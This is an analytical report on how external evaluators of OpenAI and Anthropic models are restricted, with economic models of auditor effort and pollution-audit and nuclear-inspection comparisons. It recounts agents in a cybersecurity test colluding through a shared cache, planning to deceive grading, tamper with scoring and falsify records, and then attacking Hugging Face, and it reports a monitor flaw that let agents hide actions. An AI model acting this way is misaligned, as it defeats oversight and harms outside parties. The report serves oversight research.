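| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How good are OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and what do they miss? | How can OpenAI monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment? |
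| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Not reported | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not reported |
| Systems and records | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, training and evaluation transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected public and unreleased models, the evaluations and their results, safety case documents | Model internals |
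| Staff contact | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else | Not reported | Approved researchers | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Publication | Two reports, after redaction | After redaction | After redaction, and nothing on internal-only models | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo has turned its question into four claims, which it will try to confirm or refute. "Subversion" here means working covertly against the developer's intentions.

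1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claims depend on one another. If Apollo finds no attempts at subversion in the records of internal use, that supports the third claim only if an attempt would have left a trace, which is roughly the fourth claim. Failing to elicit subversion in tests is more reassuring if training also gave the model no reason to learn it. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

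All four claims that Apollo tests concern a model that turns against its developer. They don't cover a model that helps a criminal make a weapon at his request, because that model isn't subverting anyone. OpenAI has said that the first assessments will focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. The accord's clause on controls also mentions biosecurity and chemical threats, but none of the four agreements is about either.

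Mowshowitz points out that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The Illinois auditor will mainly check this kind of compliance, and doesn't have to test a model at all. A developer could eventually have both kinds of evaluator on its premises, and neither would be responsible for sharing her findings with the other.

Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in June. If Apollo has access to the system's logs, it could look for the gap and publish what it finds. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but not report what the engineer said. The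 rule is defensible because an engineer can be wrong, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of a report by declining to confirm it.

OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. And OpenAI can withhold material in the first place on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

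### What METR had asked for

In October, METR published a proposal for assessing the alignment of a developer's models. Mother Jones describes it as an attempt at a comprehensive method for understanding the worst that a company's agents might plausibly do. METR wrote that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, including training code and the company's simulation tools. According to Mowshowitz, METR also asked to analyse incidents inside companies, with Hugging Face as its example.

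The November agreement gives METR one training run to examine. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". According to the footnote, the proposal was for a broad survey of misalignment.

This is unusually direct evidence of narrowing, because METR wrote down what it wanted to do and OpenAI conceded in writing that the contract covers less. But a proposal is partly an opening bid, and METR might not have had enough staff for a broad survey even if OpenAI had agreed to one. The agreement is still clearly better than no evaluation.

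Within the run, METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI has asked it to look for failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. If METR discovers that agents in this run hide their mistakes from the software that grades them, it can trace that behaviour through every transcript and checkpoint the agreement covers. It would apparently need a new agreement to check whether agents in an earlier run did the same, or whether the behaviour persists in a model that OpenAI's staff now use every day. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

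### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to have real permission to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator is missing. An evaluator who meets only approved staff depends on OpenAI to identify the employees with relevant information.

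Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were among the sharpest critics. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

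Balesni's account describes how a broad promise becomes a list of permissions, a step that outsiders never see. Dismissed employees may have a grievance, but the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published are consistent with the account. OpenAI reportedly fired the three for improperly sharing information during a collaboration with outside safety researchers. The dismissals may make its remaining staff more careful about what they tell an evaluator, whatever the contract allows.

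OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and request official statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims.

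No standards exist, and Anthropic concedes this about access, reporting and funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI chose these particular terms, because Anthropic had announced much wider ones for METR a month earlier under the same uncertainty. The argument that trust takes time is better, at least for evaluators new to OpenAI. It is weaker for METR, whose own list of evaluations shows that it worked with OpenAI on GPT-4 in early 2023.

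The evaluators had reason to accept even the narrower terms, which offer unreleased models, training records and checkpoints that no outsider could otherwise study. In its August report on Hugging Face, METR had said more generally that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it doesn't want to discourage them from voluntarily sharing information about serious incidents. An evaluator that refuses imperfect terms may also leave the company with no evaluator, or with a less demanding one. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, so money doesn't directly explain its choice, although it does accept free access to models and computing credits.

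### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA reported that their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic, a French technology site, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and the company's safety practices without prior approval, so its mandate covers Anthropic's conduct as well as the company's models.

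METR's team can't see customer data or legally privileged communications, and it doesn't routinely see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it generally tries to share them after an internal review when the question is important enough. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

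In return, the six accept binding agreements and work in isolation from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing.

Anthropic's publication terms for METR and OpenAI's for Apollo are more alike than the criticism of OpenAI might suggest. Both companies can redact material, but neither can remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and both evaluators can tell readers that something is missing. The terms differ more in what the evaluators can see and whom they can ask. An evaluator at Anthropic could hear about an unfamiliar problem from an engineer in the corridor and look into it that afternoon, while Apollo would first have to check whether an OpenAI engineer was on the list of people it could ask.

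METR is the exception even at Anthropic, which sorts its evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out targeted inquiries with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and can publish only with its consent. Second-tier evaluators get more access and can publish freely, subject to the same redactions as METR. The third tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR was the only organisation in it when Anthropic announced the system.

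SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may later widen SecureBio's access and rights to publish, but it first wants to see whether newer partners can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. This resembles OpenAI's argument about deepening relationships, except that Anthropic has described the later stages.

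There are also doubts about the evaluators' independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks METR isn't really independent of Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest, since Anthropic pays it directly for the first phase of its evaluation work and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has called for a ban on other significant business between embedded evaluators and the companies they assess. Anthropic thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

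A METR report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research shows what close access can produce and how much of it the public may never see. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises the report's central estimate, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a judgment that a compliance review might never have reached.

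METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. METR disclosed that the redactions include some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to take METR's word on the point that matters most for a forecast. (METR had worked on the report for months, so the work probably began before the October arrangement, and it is unclear which terms governed the redactions.)

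### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's best-documented inquiry inside a company concerned a single event, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the attack had come about. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs it from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

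The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all install software from the same internal store. Agents looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of others there. One of them began leaving messages in the store's cache, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board.

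Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce a correct flag for any task. They held back because they believed the scoring software would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, but hundreds of agents set out to deceive it. They studied how to replace the target programs, tamper with the scoring and falsify their own records. The attack on Hugging Face, which some 700 agents joined, grew out of this work.

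OpenAI first said the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. The difference matters for prevention because locking away the answers would do little to stop agents that already have them.

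A list of tests would probably not have uncovered this. The EU's Code lists collusion with other AI systems as a source of risk, so a diligent company might have tested for it, but someone would have had to design a test in which agents with impossible tasks found a shared cache and recruited hundreds of others. Investigators looking into an event don't need to imagine the scenario in advance, because they can start from the damage and work backwards. But they can't begin until there is damage, and their findings cover one set of models on one test.

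OpenAI also limited how far back the investigators could work. It set the period at 26 June to 13 July, and the engagement covered seven questions, such as whether the agents had collaborated and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Several related matters fell outside it:

- earlier incidents during training
- the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure
- OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned remedies
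- whether safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test would have prevented the attack
- whether the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents had influenced OpenAI's products, for example by generating training data

The most frustrating exclusion was the question of why the agents obeyed requests on the message board. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could have explained the behavior, but investigating this was out of scope. In its July proposal for such inquiries, METR had asked for an account of what the agents did and an explanation of how training had produced it, with access to the training data. The August report covers the agents' behavior in detail but has little on how training produced it.

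The exclusions also weakened some of the evidence within scope. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after the agents had gained administrator rights on a cluster of computers running the software store, so the agents could have altered messages before then. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely but couldn't check, because they had no transcripts from the days of the second break-in.

### Six days on site

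OpenAI first planned a two-day visit at the end of July. It invited the investigators back twice in August, after they had raised questions about the data and listed its gaps. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, covering nearly every agent that had used the main message board. Negotiation can widen an evaluation after it has begun, if the evaluator keeps pointing out what is missing and the company is willing to provide it.

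The investigators also corrected mistakes on later visits. They had taken "PHASEONE", which recurred in the agents' messages, for a project stage, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. A report written after two days would presumably have repeated the error.

Six days was still far too short for the three investigators to read the material, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process). They delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages. The agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, including inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

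The investigators used instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the transcripts, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had been instances of the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocuous description. The investigators noticed no instance of Sol lying to them, but couldn't rule it out. They say an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

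### Limits beyond the agreed scope

Longer visits would have helped with the unread transcripts, but not with the training data, because OpenAI had excluded the question that the data would have answered. A wider scope alone wouldn't have helped much either, because three people who couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days would hardly have had time to examine the causes of the attack, the second break-in and OpenAI's remedies as well.

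Confidentiality mostly limits what evaluators can publish, rather than what they can examine. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed them to publish only thirty, though they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI could have removed any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators state in the published report that, except where noted, the company redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. That statement is useful, but it was also negotiated. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

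Other engagements at OpenAI were more restrictive. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. METR and Redwood then tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents from 21 July to 11 August. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether the summary omits anything serious. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations, and Apollo's terms do allow more transparency than these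 did.

Some restrictions in that exercise were for security. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. Companies reasonably worry that evaluators will carry proprietary information to rivals, since the same few organisations examine them all. Escorts don't necessarily change what evaluators examine, although employees may speak less freely in front of them. A ban on seeing a model's architecture does limit the examination, even if it is also meant to protect security. A company can easily cite security when it would prefer not to explain a restriction, and outsiders can rarely check whether that is the real reason.

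METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Six of its staff are now based at Anthropic, without access to their colleagues' work there. If every developer offered METR the same terms, it probably couldn't accept them all. Some of the narrowing that critics attribute to OpenAI's contracts might have happened anyway, though METR's staff shortage wouldn't explain why Apollo's six people can't read Slack.

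A court could order a company to hand over records regardless of the scope it has agreed with its evaluators. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. METR's August investigation covered only one of them. If the case goes ahead, the state could ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over records of the other 79.

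## Why evaluators stay within the terms, or go beyond them

Contracts and statutes limit what an evaluation can cover, but evaluators still have to decide how much to do within those limits. New York's auditors were free to test hiring software for age bias but almost never published such a test. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, in contrast, kept asking OpenAI for more evidence. Access explains some of this difference, but evaluators also respond to what they gain or lose by going further.

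Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. In their first example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores in basic skills may work harder at teaching those skills and spend less time on curiosity or clear writing, which the test doesn't measure. Pay therefore affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

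### A model of an evaluator's effort

An evaluator can be in the same position as the teacher. She can spend effort t1 on questions that a commitment lists and effort t2 on questions that it doesn't. Each unit of effort is worth a1 to her on listed questions and a2 on unlisted ones, counting everything she gets from the work, such as fees, reputation and the satisfaction of finding something out.

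Effort also has a cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow many kinds of cost, and this is a simple one:

cost = t1²/2 + t2²/2 + k·t1·t2

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort on a task harder than the last. The number k, between −1 and 1, sets how work on one task affects the difficulty of the other. When k is positive, work on the listed questions makes work on the others harder, perhaps because the team is small and the deadline is close. When k is negative, work on one makes the other easier.

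The evaluator chooses t1 and t2 to make a1·t1 + a2·t2 minus the cost as large as possible. She stops adding effort to a task when one more unit would cost her as much as it is worth:

a1 = t1 + k·t2

a2 = t2 + k·t1

The second equation gives t2 = a2 − k·t1. Putting that into the first gives a1 = t1 + k·a2 − k²·t1, and rearranging produces the solution for t1. The same steps give t2:

t1 = (a1 − k·a2)/(1 − k²)

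t2 = (a2 − k·a1)/(1 − k²)

(If either formula gives a negative number, she does none of that task.)

Suppose a commitment raises a1 while a2 stays at 6. For example, the legislature might have set a penalty for missing a listed test, or the client might refuse to pay until the list is complete.

| k | a1 | Listed effort, t1 | Unlisted effort, t2 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
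| 0.5 | 10 | 9.33 | 1.33 | 10.67 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| −0.5 | 10 | 17.33 | 14.67 | 32 |

With k at 0.5, the evaluator at first divides her effort equally between listed and unlisted questions. When a1 reaches 12, her total effort has grown by half, but she has stopped working on unlisted questions. A regulator who counted hours or tests completed would see an improvement and might not notice that the evaluation had narrowed.

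With k at −0.5, the same increase in a1, from 6 to 10, has the opposite effect on breadth and raises unlisted effort from 12 to 14.67. This could describe an evaluator who needs a security check, a company laptop and introductions to the right engineers before she can run the listed tests. Once she has them, she can run other tests more easily.

The numbers are illustrative, and a unit of effort doesn't correspond to an hour or a dollar. Only the changes within each value of k are meaningful. The totals are larger at k = −0.5 simply because effort is less burdensome at that value.

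### Does listed work compete with other work?

In this model, whether a stronger commitment narrows an evaluation depends on the sign of k, which is an empirical question and probably differs between engagements. When three people have six days to read 1,300 transcripts, time spent on one question leaves less for the others, so k would be positive. METR's employees at Anthropic have desks there and can talk to engineers, and what they learn while answering one question may well help with the next.

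The balance between staying within the terms and going beyond them may also change during an engagement. In the first weeks, an evaluator learns how the company stores its records and who understands them, which helps with any question. Near the deadline, running another listed test means leaving out other work.

The terms of access also affect how far evaluators go beyond the required questions. In Illinois, a developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid her to take notes. She may confirm that the company followed its framework but leave with little that would help her investigate anything else. Two laws with the same list of questions could therefore lead to different work, with broader evaluations under the law that gives better access.

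The example assumes the evaluator is already inside the company. If the company would have admitted no evaluators without the commitment, unlisted effort would have been zero, so even 1.33 is an increase.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also calculate how strongly an employer should reward a task it can measure when it can't reward another task that it values. With the costs used here, and no error in measuring the listed work, their formula reduces to:

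best a1 = b1 − k·b2

Here b1 and b2 are the values of another unit of listed and unlisted effort to the employer, or in this case to the public. Suppose listed effort is worth 12 and unlisted effort 8. If k is 0.5, the best reward for listed effort is 8, well below its value of 12, because a higher reward would draw too much attention away from the unlisted questions. If k is −0.5, the best reward is 16. So a legislator who doesn't know the sign of k can't tell whether the penalty for missing a listed test is too high or too low.

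When k gets close to 1, hours on the two tasks become interchangeable, and the evaluator works only on whichever pays more. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this case with a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If those unmeasured qualities are essential and the builder will do some work without a bonus, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality.

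A flat fee wouldn't have the same effect on an AI auditor who could still lose her reputation or her next contract for missing an item on the list.

Some evidence suggests that employers think this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents on commission, when it was hard to measure what each person sold. They also note that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no explicit bonus, while franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales. The model explains both patterns, but other theories could too, and neither pattern shows how auditors behave.

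The same theory suggests an innocent reason for a narrow contract. An employer who can't easily measure an employee's main work has more reason to restrict what else she does at the office. Similarly, a company that commissions a cybersecurity evaluation may not be able to tell how hard the evaluator is looking for weaknesses. It might limit her to that subject so that she doesn't use the time and access it gives her for her own research. From outside, this limit looks the same as one meant to keep her away from something embarrassing.

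Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should often give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. For AI, this would mean hiring one evaluator to check the list and another to explore. But if k is negative, separating the work loses the benefit of shared access, unless the explorer gets the same access and can see what the other evaluator found.

### Liability, payment and curiosity

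The model treats a1 and a2 as single numbers and doesn't explain where they come from or whether one party is deliberately trying to change them. Legal liability is probably one influence on them. Suppose an auditor certifies that a developer ran the biological tests it had promised. If anyone challenges her, she can produce the promise, the test logs and her working papers. But if she also says that the AI model seems likely to worsen some users' delusions, she has no agreed criteria to defend that opinion with. The developer might sue her if she is wrong, and a user who suffered some other harm might ask why she had warned only about delusions.

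It is also much easier to prove that an auditor missed a listed item than that she should have thought of an unlisted one. In the model, this raises a1, while the risk of giving an opinion outside the criteria lowers a2. Accountants are safest in agreed-upon procedures engagements, because they give no opinion for anyone to dispute.

An auditor who notices a danger and leaves it out of her report also takes a risk, since she might later have to explain why. Illinois has had no audits yet, so it is hard to say how courts there would treat either reporting the danger or omitting it. Liability is a plausible cause of narrower AI evaluations, but the evidence from New York and OpenAI does not show that it has this effect.

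Payment may also affect whether evaluators stay within the terms. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The scale starts with self-review, then moves to a second team under the same management, then to a separate organisation that the audited company pays. It ends with an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. The paper puts most third-party audits of algorithms in the grade where the audited company pays.

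The schoolteacher's employer wants pupils to be curious even if it can't measure curiosity, but an AI company may prefer that nobody examine the unlisted questions, because an unexpected finding could delay a release. In that case the company wants the evaluation to be narrow, and the narrowing is not just a side effect of rewarding what is easy to measure.

An evaluator who hopes to be hired again can work out without being told that an unwelcome finding might lose her the next contract. Suppose a1 is 10, a2 is 6 and k is 0.5, so that she spends 1.33 units on unlisted questions. If the fear of losing the client lowers a2 to 5, she spends none.

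*Frontier AI Auditing* treats the revenue from a client as "material" when it could reasonably be seen as threatening the auditor's independence. It notes that a firm could stay below such a threshold more easily if it also worked for other kinds of AI company or did work other than auditing. A large accounting firm can do this. A specialist in frontier models has few potential clients, so it depends more on each one, but it may also be more likely to recognise an unfamiliar danger.

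Refusing fees, as METR does for its risk assessments, removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on the company. If the company can withdraw access, it still has some of the influence that paying a fee would give it.

Professional norms and personal interest can lead evaluators to do more than the terms require. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some amount of work and will do it without a bonus. A researcher who wants to know why hundreds of agents obeyed requests from strangers may look into it even if her contract doesn't reward her for it, as long as the contract allows it. This could partly explain why the investigators at OpenAI kept asking for more, while commercial auditors in New York mostly produced the required ratios. The two groups also differed in their access, clients and budgets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of motivation.

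Evaluators' research interests don't extend equally to every question the terms leave out. An organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers will probably use any spare time to look for more deception. It may be no more likely to investigate users' mental health than an evaluator with no research interests of its own.

Several of these explanations can fit the same case. When PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls, concern about fees or liability could have kept the firm close to management's description, but so could habit or a reasonable reading of the order. To separate payment from the other causes, someone has to change how auditors are paid and see whether their assessments change.

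### Changing who pays the auditor

Four economists did this in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring plants with high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures a fixed set of pollutants and sends a standard report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates the plant. Like the developers in Illinois, the plants choose and pay their own auditors.

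The court's scheme already had safeguards. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But a firm with a reputation for leniency could still win work from other plants when its three years were up. In interviews before the experiment, auditors and people at the plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of collecting and analysing the samples, so auditors often did not take all the required measurements.

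Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the arrangements at about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, which they chose at random. The other plants kept the existing system. The new arrangements had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
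- A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost of doing the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' plant readings. The auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

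Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures lay just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat measurements. Presumably, a figure just under the limit attracted little attention from the regulator.

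Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new arrangements reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent.

Some firms audited plants under both systems in the same year (9 in the first year and 15 in the second). These firms reported compliance less often where the new terms applied, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain this result. The terms of the engagement made a large difference to whether these firms reported truthfully, whatever their professional norms.

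The plants also responded, cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms together, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the treatment plants when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect. But every auditor in the scheme got it at the same time, so this evidence isn't experimental. In January 2015 the regulator issued new guidelines with random assignment, random checks, and fees that auditors and firms don't negotiate, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*.

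The experiment measured how truthfully auditors in both groups reported on the same required pollutants, not whether they looked for others. If a plant was discharging a toxic metal that wasn't on the list, even an honest auditor could have missed it entirely.

The reforms could have either narrowed or widened what auditors examined. Accuracy pay raises the value of the listed readings, so if k is positive, auditors might give less thought to the rest of their job, such as recommending how the plant could control its pollution. Random assignment and central payment make it safer to report something the plant would rather hide, which could increase a2. The experiment is a good reason to take the payment of AI evaluators seriously, but it doesn't establish that paying them differently would make them examine more.

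The repeat measurements would also be hard to adapt to open-ended work. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later, and a second team can rerun a benchmark on the same model. But to check a search for unknown risks, the second team would have to do its own search, and two competent, careful teams might find different problems. Bonuses for accuracy would therefore be easiest to offer for the listed tests.

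### Telling inspectors where to go

During the same period, the four economists ran another experiment with the Gujarat regulator, this time on its own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how they doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of plants. Inspectors normally decided which plants to visit, but the extra inspections had to be assigned at random.

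Doubling the number of inspections increased compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator decided where to go, it concentrated heavily on the plants it suspected. Half the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute the most could receive ten.

To estimate how much this discretion helped, Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator chooses its targets, using the experiment to set the model's main parameters. In their simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate is less direct than the comparison between the groups of plants because it depends on the model being roughly right about how the regulator and the plants behave.

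The result is a reason for caution about mandated minimums, because a rule that gives every plant the same chance of a visit sends inspectors to many places where they will find little. The experiment also increased the number of inspections. A legislature that added a minimum without adding staff might get worse results, because inspectors would have to give up some visits to the plants they suspected most. The required visits would then compete with the discretionary ones, as they do in the model when k is positive.

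The EU's Code sets a minimum of this kind with its four named risks, and some of the required work will probably find nothing.

Minimums are more useful when evaluators are bad at guessing where the problems are. Even in Gujarat, where inspectors could return to the same plants year after year, the regulator had poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* also describes how hard it is to regulate with poor information and few tools. An evaluator with a new model has less history to go on and may be wrong about which dangers are far-fetched, so a required test could catch a danger she would not have tested for.

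The inspectors had discretion over which plants to visit, not which pollutants to measure. The closest equivalent in AI is letting evaluators choose which models, training runs or incidents to examine. METR has some of this freedom at OpenAI, but only within a single training run. The experiment offers weaker support for letting evaluators choose which risks to study.

The inspectors also worked for the state, and they used their discretion to target the worst polluters. The plants chose and paid the private auditors in the same region, many of whom invented readings when given similar freedom. Writing broader discretion into an AI evaluator's contract may achieve little if she expects to lose the client for using it.

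Neither experiment changed what auditors had to examine, so neither can reveal the sign of k. Changing this might be easier with AI than with factories, because researchers can give many evaluators copies of the same model. They could build several faults into the model and write a list of required tests that covers only some of them. Every evaluator would get the same access, time and basic fee, but some would also get a bonus for completing the list. If those with the bonus found fewer of the faults outside the list, the required tests would be drawing effort away from other work. If they found more, the tests would be helping with that work. The researchers could repeat the experiment with two days of access and with twenty, since the result might well change with the time available.

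## How nuclear inspectors' mandate was widened

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. For about twenty years, its inspectors mostly checked the material that governments declared to them. They began to search for undeclared material only in the 1990s, after the Gulf War had exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a country they had been visiting twice a year.

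### What a comprehensive agreement covers

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (IAEA, 1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, and the agency has the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it.

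The main method is accounting. The state divides its nuclear facilities into "material balance areas" and keeps separate books for each. From time to time the operator takes stock of what is physically there, and the inspectors check the result:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. Its books should show 520 kg. If the stocktaking total is 518.5 kg, then 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. Measurement error could explain that difference if the measurements were accurate only to within 2 kg, but not if they were accurate to within half a kilogram.

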